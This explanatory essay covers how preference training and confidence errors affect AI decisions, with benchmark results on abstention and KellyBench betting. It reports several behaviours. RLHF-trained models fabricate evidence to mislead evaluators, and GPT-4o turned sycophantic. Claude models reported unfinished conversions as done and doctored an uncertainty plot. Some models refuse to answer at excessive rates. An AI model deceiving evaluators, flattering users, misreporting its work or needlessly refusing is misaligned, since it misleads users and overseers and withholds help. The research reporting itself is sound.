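| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
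| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

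### The dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues presented these results as an unintended effect of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs probably caused much of the effect. The training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so the assistant usually could not have known the answer. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument but none of the story, so they could not check the answer either. The training could therefore improve little besides how persuasive the argument sounded. When the critics repeated the original training, the assistant ended up choosing the same answer letter for about 98% of questions.

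They then reran the story task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched the assistant to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason step by step. Reward and accuracy now rose together. When they used the new assistant but cut the story as before, accuracy was much lower, though it did not fall during training as it had in the original set-up. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference, but not all of it.

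Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They also said they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long source. They stand by their claim to have shown unintended deception, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended deception.

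The point about time has some merit, since few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, and raters of long reports or large programs are in a similar position. But the time limit does not explain why the assistant itself had to answer without the story. The experiment is better evidence about training when nobody can check the answer than about RLHF in general.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluations, retrain the coding model or test the task-specific reward. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. They question how much it happens when developers train on paid annotators' judgements.

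A model's remaining errors can become more convincing on average even as its accuracy rises. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 100 answers, and raters notice 12 of them. If each of three rounds of training halves the errors that raters notice and doesn't change the rest, the model is left with 1.5 errors that raters notice and 8 that they miss. It now makes fewer than half as many errors, but the share that raters miss has risen from 40% to 84%. Someone who relied on their own ability to spot mistakes would therefore trust a larger share of the better model's errors.

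### When the reward rises and quality falls

Training can also go wrong when raters judge well, because the assistant optimises a reward model's estimate of their judgement. In over-optimisation, the reward keeps rising after the quality it stands for has begun to fall. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised one still scores well on them, but the score no longer measures the goal.

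Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the effect by letting a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimised an assistant against a small reward model and scored the results with both. In reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

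R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained assistant and its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). All of the gain has gone by d = e^(α/β), which is 2.7 times as far from the start. Larger reward models have a smaller β, so the peak comes later and is higher. With α = 1, for example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises the best score from 1.8 to 3.1.

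Dropping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements are the measure of quality.

More ratings help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from training that is roughly proportional to

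√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation mostly exploits the reward model's errors. If the developer raises K to match, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases the achievable gain by only about a quarter. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted this pattern closely.

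All these experiments measure quality by another model's judgement. The curves show how far a learned reward can drift from the preferences it was trained to predict, but not how far those preferences differ from what people would think after seeing the outcome. A developer could collect enough ratings to eliminate the first gap and still train an assistant that leads people to buy the wrong television. Anthropic has checked for over-optimisation by training two reward models on separate halves of its data and optimising against only one. This check would not reveal a mistake that raters make in both halves.

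### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

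The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. It did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings, and it noted that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. The episode is therefore good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence of how much training on user ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

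OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the new reward. A small group of users tried the update and liked it, but immediate approval can't show whether the advice is good. The automated tests also looked good, but neither the trial nor the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

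OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. Long-term satisfaction is a better signal than short-term feedback, but it still doesn't measure the outcome, because people may remain pleased with bad advice if they never notice its effects.

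### Work that looks finished

The same problem arises when assistants carry out long tasks and report on the results. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, describes AI models that often skipped the harder parts of large tasks, then reported success. Its author, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, drew mainly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Asked to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous operations, Opus 4.5 added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they covered only the unchanged code. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it answered that it hadn't.

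Greenblatt almost never saw the models volunteer that they might have done a task badly. Other models that reviewed the work often accepted inflated descriptions of it, but did better when told exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it mainly to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning.

That explanation is plausible but untested. In the post, Greenblatt describes personal experience, mostly with unusually difficult tasks that the models worked on for long periods without supervision, and expects the problems to be less common in ordinary programming. Some of the problems may also come from limited ability rather than a learned habit. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the specific behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks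 where even experts disagree about the quality of the work.

In the online discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company objected that current models do not scheme against their developers and generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt largely agreed. Others reported similar experiences, and one quoted the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who had used Claude to help write a paper. When Schwartz asked for a band showing the uncertainty in a result, Claude left out one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better. A reader would have used the plot to judge how reliable the result was.

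Another participant pointed out that much of the work that is hard to check now becomes easier to check later. Six months on, for example, events may have shown whether a strategy memo was sound. Developers could train on those outcomes, as well as on follow-up questions and late complaints. This would replace RLHS's simulated outcomes with real ones, but it would be slow. Developers would also need many outcomes to distinguish good advice from lucky advice, because even a plan with a 90% chance of success fails one time in ten.

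## From stated confidence to a choice

The threshold rule uses a probability and the penalty for an error to decide whether to act or abstain. A model can report a usable probability and still choose some other way. In 2026, several researchers tested whether models follow the rule by telling them the penalty for errors and comparing their choices with the ones their own confidence implied.

### Penalties from 0 to 100

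Wang and colleagues call their version of this test RiskEval. They told each model that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost L points and "ABSTAIN" earned nothing. They also asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence. They varied L from 0 to 100, kept the rest of the prompt the same, and never revealed the threshold. They tested ten models on GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the hardest of the three.

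At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. Yet abstention hardly rose as the penalties grew. Stated confidence also stayed flat, as it should, because a penalty doesn't change whether an answer is right.

Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model makes the choice that the threshold rule would make from its stated confidence. Normalised regret is an average over all questions. Each question scores zero if the model's choice matches the rule's, and the distance between stated confidence and the threshold if it differs. With L = 10, a question answered at 70% confidence scores 0.209, and one answered at 90% scores only 0.009.

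The table shows five of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are points per question divided by 1 + L, so abstaining on everything scores 0 and getting everything wrong scores close to −1.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Score, own choices | Score, threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67.0% | 0.580 | 25.6% | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
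| GPT-5-nano | 50.6% | 0.479 | 19.2% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 88.8% | 0.499 | 40.3% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76.1% | 0.474 | 11.9% | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 93.5% | 0.816 | 49.2% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Regret is calculated from the model's stated confidence, so a model can have low regret and still make bad decisions. Qwen3-Next-Think has the lowest regret in the table and also the worst score. It was so overconfident that its stated confidence made answering look close to the right choice.

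Wang and colleagues write that models "almost never abstain" under high penalties, which is slightly too strong. A model that always answers scores its accuracy minus the threshold, so GPT-5-mini would have needed an accuracy of at least 37% to score −0.537 by always answering. Its other results suggest a much lower accuracy, so it probably abstained on some questions. Even so, the models failed to abstain much more often when penalties rose.

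### Why the rule helps when confidence is poor

For the last column of the table, the researchers discarded every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. This helped all ten models on HLE even though their confidence was far too high, because the rule depends only on whether the confidence is below the threshold. If GPT-5-mini was overconfident at every level, only about 9% of its answers were right. At L = 10, an answer with that chance of being right loses 9.0 points on average. The expected loss is still 2.6 points at the model's stated confidence of 67%, so abstaining is better in either case.

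Overconfidence causes harm when it raises confidence in wrong answers above the threshold. This is why the rule almost completely fixed the results of GPT-5-nano, which stated 51% confidence on average, but left Qwen3-Next-Think at −0.369.

Most of the gain comes from answering fewer questions rather than from picking out the right answers. Even with the rule, all ten models scored below zero on HLE, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. On GPQA Diamond at the same penalties, the rule raised Gemini-3-Flash from −0.063 and GPT-5-mini from −0.181 to just 0.007 each. The rule can also hurt an underconfident model. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano stated 81% confidence on average but got about 97% of its answers right, and the rule cut its score from 0.005 to 0.002 by discarding correct answers.

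Wang and colleagues also told the models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if they were "not confident enough". Abstention, consistency and regret hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to a deep tendency to answer, but the prompt may also have contributed, because it still called for the model's best answer and set no threshold for "enough" confidence. A model that writes its answer first has also made its choice before it states its confidence, although reasoning models could have worked out both beforehand.

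### Stating the threshold outright

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the prompt, which can remove one of these doubts. In their 2026 experiment, the four commercial models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) points out that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstains.

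Moon tested 12 checkpoints of smaller open models, from four model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon prompted them to abstain if their probability of being correct was below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of factual questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

The models were not responding to the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line in the prompt and by 5.5 points without it. One checkpoint made inconsistent choices on 40% of questions, for example by declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a stricter one. In eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the same increase in the threshold changed abstention by between −0.6 and +4.8 points when the prompt included the line. A developer who measured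 only how often these models abstained could easily conclude that they were adjusting their answers to the stakes.

### Paying the model to abstain

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, had more success with a prompt that asks for the model's confidence, announces payoffs, and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is more than 0.4 only when p exceeds 0.7.

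The researchers asked the model for a best guess after each abstention to check whether it was abstaining on questions it would have answered wrongly. In the table below, targeting is the share of wrong answers the model withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld. The results are for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure.

| Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Targeting |
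|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. Asking the model for its confidence seems to have kept it from abstaining indiscriminately, since without that request it withheld many more right answers.

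Zong and colleagues report that, averaged across three models, their prompt improved targeting by 28.7% over the best alternative that answered equally many questions. Targeting improved by 78% for the small Llama-3-8B and by 16% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but for GPT-5 mini it was 8% worse than discarding the answers with the lowest stated confidence.

All three models also earned less from their answers than they would have by abstaining on those questions. GPT-5 mini's answers earned an average of 0.29 points each, while abstaining would have earned 0.4. The prompt therefore made the models more selective, but not selective enough for the stated payoffs.

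The models also did not respond to the payoffs in proportion. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 should move the threshold for answering from 0.7 to 0.994, but Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining mattered far more than the penalty. Moon's models did not respond to the size of that reward either. Moon suggests they respond instead to whether abstaining earns anything at all.

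### Acting on a case or passing it on

In a workplace, an assistant can often hand a case to a person instead of acting on it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied this choice with eight models and records of real decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether reviewers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. A fifth task, kept separate, used moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. A prediction counted as right if it matched the record, even if the recorded decision was a lender's mistake.

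Escalating a decision takes a fixed amount of human labour, counted here as a loss of 1. Acting on the prediction loses nothing if it is right and R if it is wrong. A model with probability p of being right should therefore act when R(1 − p) is at most 1, meaning p is at least 1 − 1/R. If an error is four times as bad as a review, the threshold is 75%.

To separate the choice from the model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers gave the model an accuracy figure, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The model made its prediction and then, in a second turn, chose whether to act on it or escalate the case. At first, the prompt included no information about costs. The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half its cases.

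This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. It was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for a much larger Qwen3.5 model. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, so the fitted line implies that they would escalate most cases even if the figure they were given was 100% accuracy. None of these defaults is wrong in itself, since the models weren't told any costs. But GPT-5-mini's would suit errors that cost about twice as much as a review, and GPT-5-nano's would suit errors that cost about 11 times as much. A company that replaced one with the other would greatly change how many cases reached its staff, perhaps without realizing why.

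DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also estimated the accuracy each model attributed to itself, by removing the accuracy figure from the prompt and seeing how often the model escalated. The self-attributed accuracy was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. For GPT-5-mini it averaged 80%, close to the actual 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. It was up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some toxic comments. These estimates assume that a model treats its own view of its accuracy like a figure in the prompt, which may not hold.

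### Reasoning about the cost

The researchers next measured how often two models made the correct choice when an error cost four times as much as a review.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost of an error added | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Only the prompts that stated the stakes were a fair test, because a model that wasn't told the stakes could not know that the threshold was 75%. Qwen3.5-9B used this information well only when it could also reason at length.

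Training on worked reasoning did better still. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on responses that took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by R to get the expected loss from acting, and compared it with 1. At 91% accuracy and R = 4, for example, the expected loss is 0.36, so the model should act. At R = 20 it is 1.8, so the model should escalate. The trained model was right in essentially every test, including all those on film ratings, which were not in its training data. But the tests used the same six values of R as the training, so they don't show how the model would handle a new one.

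The training taught the model to do a calculation, but not to estimate its own accuracy. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly. Its choices were right about 84% of the time overall, but only 48% to 68% of the time at R = 4, where the exact figure matters most.

Moon tried the harder task of training a model to apply a threshold to its own chance of being correct. The training examples for OLMo 3 7B showed whether to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, with no worked reasoning and no probability in the prompt. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold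 rose, but asking for a short reply undid its caution too.

### Choosing when the odds are known

Some models may be bad at weighing probabilities against payoffs. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested this with choices between two gambles, which don't depend on the model's knowledge of facts. Twenty models and 360 people in the United States were given variations on three pairs of gambles. Some versions stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs. The versions also differed in the order of the options, whether they were presented as gains or losses, and the kind of explanation requested.

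The models fell into two clusters. The choices of the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal agent that always maximises the expected payoff. Those of conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, correlated at below 0.5. The conversational models' choices often changed with the order of the options or with whether they were framed as gains or losses, which hardly affected the reasoning models. Replacing stated odds with a list of past payoffs moved the choices of all the leading models further from the ideal agent's, and the conversational models' choices moved much more.

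Neither cluster chose as people did. The closest match, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with the human choices. People's choices had a correlation of 0.14 with the ideal agent's, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to choose differently from it. Yet people were less swayed by order and framing than the conversational models were, and people moved closer to the ideal agent when they saw past payoffs instead of stated odds.

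Comparisons of related open models suggest that the main difference between the clusters is training in mathematical reasoning. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's ordinary assistant is in the conversational cluster, while its mathematical version is in the reasoning cluster. Checkpoints from successive training stages showed no systematic effect of DPO or RLVR, so Ge and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning may create the split. This is some evidence against blaming preference training for poor choices under risk, but it comes from only three pairs of gambles. A lower expected payoff might also be a reasonable choice for someone who could not afford a large loss.

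Skill with gambles does not guarantee good decisions about when to answer. Two of the models that did badly on HLE in RiskEval, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think and Qwen3-Next-Think, were reasoning models. Moon found a similar gap after telling models the probability that their own answer was correct and asking whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching between answering and abstaining exactly where the threshold requires, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt posed only the abstract choice, without the question and answer. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better with a supplied probability, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

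### Habit, exam conditions or a different belief

Wang and colleagues' explanation, that models have a habit of answering, fits RiskEval's results and the training incentives to guess, but it doesn't fit models that are too cautious. When Zong and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it answered 0.2% of the questions. Moon cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although its instructions set the threshold at only 10%. These models seem to have a default level of caution that depends heavily on wording and only weakly on the stated penalty for error.

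Exam-like prompts may set that default too low. RiskEval addressed each model as a "careful expert test-taker", and a good test-taker seldom leaves a question blank. In Moon's wording experiments, the standard instruction at a threshold of 0.75 led to 20% abstention, and a version with point penalties at the same threshold led to 24%. Simple permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, led to 55%. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions, so that abstaining was always best. Even then, according to Moon, telling models to abstain affected them more than the size of the penalty did.

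Exam conditions are probably not the whole explanation, because the models in *Act or Escalate?* also had very different defaults on business decisions. None of these experiments held the stakes constant and varied only whether the task looked like an exam, so the size of this effect is unknown.

A third possibility is that stated confidence does not express the belief behind the choice. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, then chose whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Their stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

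A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, because if a model abstains below some level of confidence, that confidence will predict its choices well. For the four models without extended reasoning, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In Gemma 4, activations recorded just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with 0.66. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. The argument is weaker for reasoning models, in which token probabilities often contained less information about correctness than stated confidence did.

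This link between confidence and choice can hold alongside RiskEval's result, because a model may abstain on the answers it is least confident about and still keep the same cut-off whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 100. Kumaran did not vary the penalty, so the experiment cannot show whether the cut-off would have moved.

A hidden belief that differed from its stated confidence would not justify GPT-5-mini's choices in RiskEval either. Answering at a penalty of 10 or more makes sense only if the model is at least 91% sure of its answer, and GPT-5-mini got most of these questions wrong. If it was that sure, its decisions matched its belief, but the belief was even more overconfident than the 67% it stated.

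These tests all used either small open models or models that newer ones have since surpassed. Moon's test, the most recent, dates from November 2026 and included none of the leading commercial models. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, so their successors may respond to stated penalties better than RiskEval suggests.

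## What errors in confidence cost when decisions repeat

The tests of thresholds and penalties scored each decision separately and then averaged the scores. That average predicts the long-run losses from an assistant's mistakes only if the losses simply add up. Losses can also compound when each decision puts at risk what earlier ones left, and they can happen all at once when many copies of one model make the same mistake.

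### Losses that add up

Suppose an assistant decides 10,000 refund requests, with a 2% chance of getting each one wrong, and each error costs the company $50. The company should expect 200 errors, at a cost of $10,000. If the errors are independent, their number has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so about 19 times in 20 the total cost will fall between $8,600 and $11,400.

Overconfidence still costs money when decisions repeat. If the assistant puts its error rate at 1% when it is actually 2%, the company will budget half of what it needs for errors, and may let the assistant decide cases that a person should have reviewed. But the cost grows only in proportion to the number of decisions, and the company will discover the mistake within the first few thousand cases.

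The decision threshold suits losses of this kind because it maximizes the expected score on each decision. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should always put the dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

### Losses that compound

Most of the paper concerns a gambler who does reinvest. A private wire brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them at even money, but some of the messages are wrong. Staking everything on each game gives him the highest expected wealth. If the wire is right 55% of the time, his expected wealth after ten such bets is 1.1¹⁰, about 2.6 times what he started with, but his chance of having any money left is 0.55¹⁰, about 0.25%.

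Kelly therefore had the gambler maximise the average growth in the logarithm of his wealth. Each bet multiplies wealth by some factor, so the logarithms of the factors add up, and over many bets their average settles at its expected value. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of his wealth at even money and wins with probability w, the growth per bet is

w ln(1 + f) + (1 − w) ln(1 − f).

The derivative is zero at f = 2w − 1, now called the Kelly stake. In an endless series of bets, a gambler who uses it eventually gets ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stays ahead. Kelly accepted that if the betting stopped after a set number of rounds, the best stake would depend on how the gambler weighed being broke against having a fortune.

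The same reasoning covers bets with several outcomes. Let q(s) be the probability that the odds imply for outcome s, so that a winning £1 bet returns £1/q(s), and assume that the bookmaker takes no margin. A gambler who divides all his wealth among the outcomes in proportion to his beliefs p(s) has p(s)/q(s) times as much when s occurs. If the true probabilities are p*(s), his average growth is

Σ p*(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)) = Σ p*(s) ln(p*(s)/q(s)) − Σ p*(s) ln(p*(s)/p(s)).

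Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, write this as

growth = D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance that also appears in the RLHF penalty. The first term is what a gambler with perfect knowledge would gain from the market's errors. The second is the price of the gambler's own wrong beliefs, and it is zero only if those beliefs are exactly right. Growth also equals the market's expected log score minus the gambler's, so each 0.01 by which a forecaster's log score is worse costs about 1% of wealth per bet.

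### A bet with a 55% chance

Suppose an even-money bet has a true 55% chance of winning. A gambler who believes the chance is 65% puts 65% of his wealth on winning and 35% on losing. The 35% on each side cancels out, which leaves a stake of 30% on winning. The market's error, treating the chance as 50%, adds 0.0050 per bet to his expected log growth. His own error subtracts 0.0212, so his growth is −0.0162 per bet.

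The table shows the Kelly stake for five beliefs about the same bet. The last column is the median result.

| Believed chance | Stake | Expected gain on one bet | Growth per bet | Wealth after 200 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 times the start |
| 52.5% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.38% | 2.1 times |
| 55% | 10% | 1.0% | 0.50% | 2.7 times |
| 60% | 20% | 2.0% | −0.01% | 0.97 times |
| 65% | 30% | 3.0% | −1.6% | 0.04 times |

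The 30% stake has three times the expected gain of the 10% stake on any single bet. Its expected wealth after 200 bets is also far higher, at 1.03²⁰⁰ ≈ 369 times the starting amount, compared with 7.3 times for the 10% stake. But a few extremely lucky sequences account for nearly all of that expectation. A gambler who stakes 30% needs at least 116 wins in 200 to make a profit, and has about a 22% chance of getting them. One who stakes 10% needs at least 106, and has about a 74% chance. Someone who judged each bet separately by its expected gain would therefore choose the 30% stake, even though it usually ends in near-total loss.

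Overconfidence and underconfidence have different costs here. A gambler who estimates the chance at between 50% and 55% gives up some growth but does not lose money in the long run. An estimate of about 60%, five points too high, wipes out all the growth because it is as far from the true chance as the odds are. Above that, the gambler loses money, and the losses grow with every further point. To profit in the long run, the gambler has to be more accurate than whoever set the odds.

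Staking less than the formula recommends partly protects against overconfidence. If the gambler who believes his chance of winning is 65% bets only a quarter of his Kelly stake, or 7.5%, his wealth grows by 0.47% a bet, close to the maximum. But if the true chance is 50%, he has no advantage, and even the smaller stake shrinks his wealth by 0.28% a bet.

Small errors in confidence also compound in long tasks where no money is at stake. Suppose a software agent takes 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. The agent will succeed 37% of the time. If it were 99.9% confident in each step, it would expect to succeed 90% of the time. An error of less than one percentage point per step therefore becomes an error of about 54 points for the whole task. Real jobs are less fragile than this because agents that test their work can catch some of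 their mistakes.

### A simulated season of football betting

KellyBench tests whether AI models can manage compounding bets. Grady and colleagues at the company General Reasoning had five models bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with instructions to make their money grow as much as possible in the long run. The models received match results going back to 1993, player statistics and bookmakers' odds. They wrote their own forecasting programs, bet on each of 120 matchdays, and received each matchday's results before the next. Each model went through the season five times.

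| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything | Log score, model minus market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 0.080 |

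Every model lost money on average, and six of the 25 runs lost everything. The models whose forecasts were furthest behind the market's lost the most. By the growth formula, a gambler who staked fully on forecasts with a log score 0.016 worse than the market's would lose about 1.6% of their money per bet, as in the 65% example. At that rate, GPT-5.4's average of 115 bets per season would have left it with about a sixth of its money. It mostly staked fixed shares of 4% to 8%, or pennies, and lost far less.

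In 22 of the 25 runs, the forecasts systematically misjudged draws and unlikely winners. For example, in one run Claude Opus 4.6's program gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating the champions, Manchester City, in the first match of the season. A winning £1 bet on Burnley returned £8, which implies a 12.5% chance. At net odds of 7 to 1, the program's forecast gives a Kelly stake of (7 × 0.401 − 0.599)/7, or about 32% of the bankroll. The program staked a quarter of that, £17 out of £220, plus £11 on two other bets on the match, and lost all £28. If the bookmakers' figure was right, repeating the Burnley bet at the full Kelly stake would shrink wealth by about 17% each time, and at a quarter of that stake by 1.7%. Claude then rebuilt its program to use the bookmakers' odds and finished the season almost level.

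Other models identified their errors but did not correct them. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three critiques of its own method that correctly criticized its fixed 25% chance of a draw and exaggerated home advantage, but it never fixed either. In seven runs, a model wrote code for the Kelly stake but never used it when placing bets. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version, repeatedly failed to run it, and then accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. Better calibration would not have prevented this failure of execution.

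Cautious betting sometimes made up for poor forecasts. Claude's most profitable run used a program whose test on past seasons had shown an impossible return of 9,858%, because data from the answers had leaked into the test. The program capped each stake at 8% of the bankroll, and the run returned 21.5%. Luck probably helped too. When Grady and colleagues resampled Claude's daily results, about a third of the simulated seasons were profitable.

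### What the season does and doesn't measure

The task was hard for reasons unrelated to confidence. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so even a gambler whose forecasts matched the market's would lose about 5% of each stake on average. The Premier League is among the most closely studied betting markets, and the models lacked some of the information behind the odds, such as late injury news. All 25 runs covered the same matches, so one unusual season could affect every result.

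The rules required at least one bet on every matchday, but a bet could be as small as a penny. Losing 120 penny bets would cost £1.20 out of £220, or 0.5%. A model that found it had no advantage could therefore have beaten all five averages by betting pennies. GPT-5.4 came close to this policy in one run, where it measured its own log score at 0.974 against the market's 0.971 and bet pennies on 60% of matchdays.

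People did somewhat better under the same conditions, though the sample is tiny. A specialist with two years' experience of football modelling spent a week on the task and made 5.1% on only 39 bets. The specialist's own probabilities gave the strategy a 38% chance of losing money. An AI researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%. A standard statistical method from 1997 lost 15.4%. That was better than three of the five models, although the method is described at one point in the paper as beating all five.

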